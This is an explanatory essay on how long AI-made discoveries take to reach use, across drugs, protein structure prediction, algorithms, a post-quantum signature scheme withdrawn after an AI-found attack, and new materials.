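No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so any count depends on who labels the drugs. The label is broad, as three of the drugs furthest along show.

| Drug | Disease | What computers did | Position in late 2026 |
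|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Modelled molecules for an established target | FDA decision due in March 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Helped engineer an antibody to an established target | In phase III since December 2025 |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Ranked the target and generated the molecule | In phase III since September 2026 |

Zasocitinib may well be approved first. In a head-to-head trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on an approved drug with the same target, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. But IntuitionLabs traces the drug to molecular physics simulations, and many people would not call those AI. Approval in March 2027 would come about 11 years after the simulations began around 2016, almost the same lag as rentosertib's.

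GB-0895 reached phase III within four years, according to its maker, Generate:Biomedicines, compared with seven for rentosertib. The drug is an antibody against a protein that an approved asthma drug already blocks, so the company had good reason to expect a longer-lasting version to work. It announced phase III after testing the drug in 96 people in phase I. That trial started nine months before rentosertib's, so Insilico's claim that its own is the world's first phase III trial of a drug from generative AI depends on a narrow definition.

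Many drugs that moved quickly through early research have not reached the market. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020, after less than 12 months of exploratory research. Its developer dropped it two years later because it did not meet the trial's criteria. BEN-2293, an eczema treatment from the London company BenevolentAI, proved safe in 2023 but did not relieve itching or inflammation. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, showed limited benefit and that its maker dropped it in 2025.

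*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, by Haque and Sai-Palm, gives a wider count. Its figures, as reported by IntuitionLabs, show that 117 drugs developed with some help from AI had entered human trials by December 2025. Sixty of them had completed phase I, and eight had completed phase II. Many of the drugs had not been in trials for long, so these figures are a poor guide to how many will fail.

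Another possible explanation for the high phase I pass rate of AI-discovered drugs is that companies chose easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' argument that most of these projects use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If so, it would not be surprising that the drugs do no better than others in phase II.

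### When the drug already existed

AI has helped one treatment reach patients in months. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI published a proposal to treat COVID-19 with baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug. They had found it by using software to search a large network of facts drawn from scientific papers, and chose it because it calms inflammation and might also stop the virus entering cells. The FDA authorised emergency use that November, after a trial of about 1,000 patients, and gave full approval in May 2022.

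Baricitinib's lag was nine months to first use and 27 months to approval. It was quick because doctors had prescribed the drug for years and knew its side effects, factories were already making it, and there were plenty of patients during the pandemic. This approval is consistent with IntuitionLabs' count because AI found a new use for the drug rather than the drug itself.

In the same month, researchers at MIT announced that AI had found a powerful antibiotic, which they named halicin. It too was an existing compound, but companies had studied it only as a possible diabetes treatment and had never sold it. Halicin killed several drug-resistant bacteria in mice, and newspapers around the world covered it. Five years later it had still not entered human trials. New antibiotics sell poorly because doctors try to use them as little as possible, so the lack of a willing developer may explain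 as much of the delay as the science does.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind released the program and its first large set of predictions in July 2021, and a year later offered more than 200 million predictions for free. Biologists could use them immediately, so AlphaFold had almost no lag as a research tool.

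It is harder to say whether AlphaFold has shortened the path to treatments. The best-known evidence is an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. The analysis, which Google DeepMind summarised in *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025), found that research linked to AlphaFold was about twice as likely to be cited in clinical papers as typical work in structural biology, and also more likely to be cited in patents.

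This comparison measures how often research was cited, not how soon, although the two are hard to separate with only about four years of data. A bigger problem is that scientists choose when to use AlphaFold. Labs that adopt new tools early may be better funded or more interested in disease, so their papers might have attracted clinical citations anyway. A fairer test would compare proteins instead of papers. If AlphaFold speeds up translation, clinical interest since 2021 should have risen more for proteins whose shapes had been unknown than for those whose shapes were already known.

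Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind, was founded in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold's technology. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but by mid-2026 it had not tested a drug in people and had moved its target for a first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Five years without a human trial is not slow for a drug company. The median time from founding to first human trial was 6.5 years for the 63 companies in Haque and Sai-Palm's count, according to IntuitionLabs. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape, which is only one of many things a drug designer needs to know.

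### Algorithms that Google could install itself

Some of the shortest lags have been in software. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

One result was a short formula for deciding which machine in a data centre should run which job. Jobs need both processing power and memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what remains of the other. Google tested the formula in a simulator on records of past jobs, then installed it across its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. The formula had been running for more than a year when it was announced, so the lag from publication to deployment was negative, as it was for some of the patents on AI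 methods.

Another result made a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These are modest improvements to existing systems, as were most of the events in Project Hindsight.

Deployment was easier because the company that found the formula also owned the computers, so it had nobody else to persuade. Engineers could also test the formula quickly in a simulator and remove it if it caused trouble. They preferred it to a neural network that did the same job, partly because they could read the formula and predict what it would do.

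Outsiders can adopt an algorithm quickly too. AlphaDev, an earlier DeepMind system, found slightly shorter instructions for sorting a few items. The volunteers who maintain a standard library for the programming language C++ had accepted the new code by the time DeepMind published the work in June 2023. Developers who used the library got the faster version with their next update, often without noticing.

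### Algorithms with no use yet

Some algorithms are important discoveries but make no practical difference. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain small matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. This pleased mathematicians, but computer chips are designed around the ordinary way of multiplying matrices, and a method with fewer multiplications usually needs more additions.

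The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a more striking example in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In October of that year, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform, and multiply whole numbers, in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the length of the input. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones, medical scanners and music players depend on it. Most experts had believed that no algorithm could multiply in fewer than n log n steps.

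Nobody seems to have put either algorithm to practical use. Such results describe what happens as n grows without limit, and for inputs of realistic size the extra work in each step can outweigh the reduction in steps. In 2019 the mathematicians David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found the first way to multiply in n log n steps, but their proof applies only to numbers with at least 2 to the power of 1729¹² digits, which no computer could ever store, and programmers still use older methods.

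In November OpenAI went further with the Fourier transform. It proved that a computer that can only add numbers and multiply them by constants can do the transform in about n × √(log n) operations, and that no method can do better under that restriction. For a million data points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method would be at most about 4.5 times as fast as the standard n × log n method, and only if it had no extra overhead. A gain of that size would be valuable, but chips often spend more time moving the data for a Fourier transform than doing the arithmetic.

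AlphaEvolve started with a problem Google had and measured each version of its solution by how well it solved that problem. OpenAI's algorithms instead show what is possible. If someone found a practical version, it could be adopted within weeks because software is easy to install, but finding one could take years or prove impossible.

### A signature scheme withdrawn in a day

One AI-made finding removed a technology, the digital signature method HAWK, within a day of publication. Digital signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

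On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of a HAWK key. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so a key meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take only 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

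The one-day lag is not comparable with the others, because nobody was using HAWK. Its designers only had to announce a decision, and no company had to replace anything.

Removing a technology already in use takes much longer. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, which websites used in their security certificates, was weaker than its designers intended. The major browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in 2017, and the American standards agency has given government suppliers until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1 altogether. The attack on HAWK came before it was deployed. If HAWK had already been protecting bank payments or software updates, removing it might have taken closer to 12 or 25 years than a single day.

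### New materials, and whether they are new

AI has proposed far more materials than laboratories have made. In November 2023 Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that had predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and classified about 380,000 of them as stable enough to be worth making. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. On the same day, a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

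Chemists soon disputed both results. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had not made any new materials. Their main objection was that the predictions assumed each kind of atom sits in its own fixed place in the crystal, whereas in many real compounds two similar metals share the same places at random. About two-thirds of the A-Lab's successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. The Berkeley team defended its work by arguing that it had aimed to show that a robot could make the compounds on its list.

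Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials scientists, looked through GNoME's list. They found many small variations on known compounds, and thousands containing radioactive elements too rare for practical use. They saw little evidence of compounds that were all three of new, believable and useful.

If a proposed compound is already known, its time to deployment shouldn't be measured from the AI's proposal. Even with a new crystal, someone still has to find a use for it, make it cheaply in bulk and show that it lasts. The American government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated in 2011 that new materials typically take 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use, so it would be surprising if anything from GNoME's list were on sale yet.

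In a more focused search, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18, then made and tested one that could replace much of the lithium in a battery. They had a working prototype in under nine months. A battery company would still need to know whether the material survives years of charging, and there is no quick test for that.

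The most encouraging study of AI and new materials is unreliable. In 2024 a doctoral student at MIT reported that AI had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent applications and 17% more product innovation. Those figures would have been the best evidence that faster discovery quickly leads to more products, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

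### Why the quick cases appear first

These cases can't show that AI shortens lags in general, because the slow ones have not had time to finish. Companies began testing AI-designed drugs in people only in 2020, and the target for rentosertib was identified in 2019. Any completed lag for a drug project of this kind therefore couldn't yet be much longer than seven years.

Some discoveries would likely succeed quickly even if AI had changed nothing. The calculation of a tenfold jump used medical lags with a median of 24 years. With those lags, about 7% of the discoveries that eventually succeed would do so within seven years.

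Companies also choose what to announce. Google reported the AlphaEvolve formula after it had worked for a year, and nobody outside the company knows how many other formulas failed in the simulator. Insilico's average of 12 to 18 months covers 22 projects that produced a candidate and leaves out any that didn't.

Following all 117 drugs in Haque and Sai-Palm's count, including those that companies drop, could provide a better test. About 7.9% of ordinary drugs that enter phase I are eventually approved. At that rate, about nine of the 117 would be approved. If AI raises the phase I pass rate from 50% to 85% and later pass rates stay the same, the number would be about 16. Either way, most of the approvals would probably come in the 2030s.
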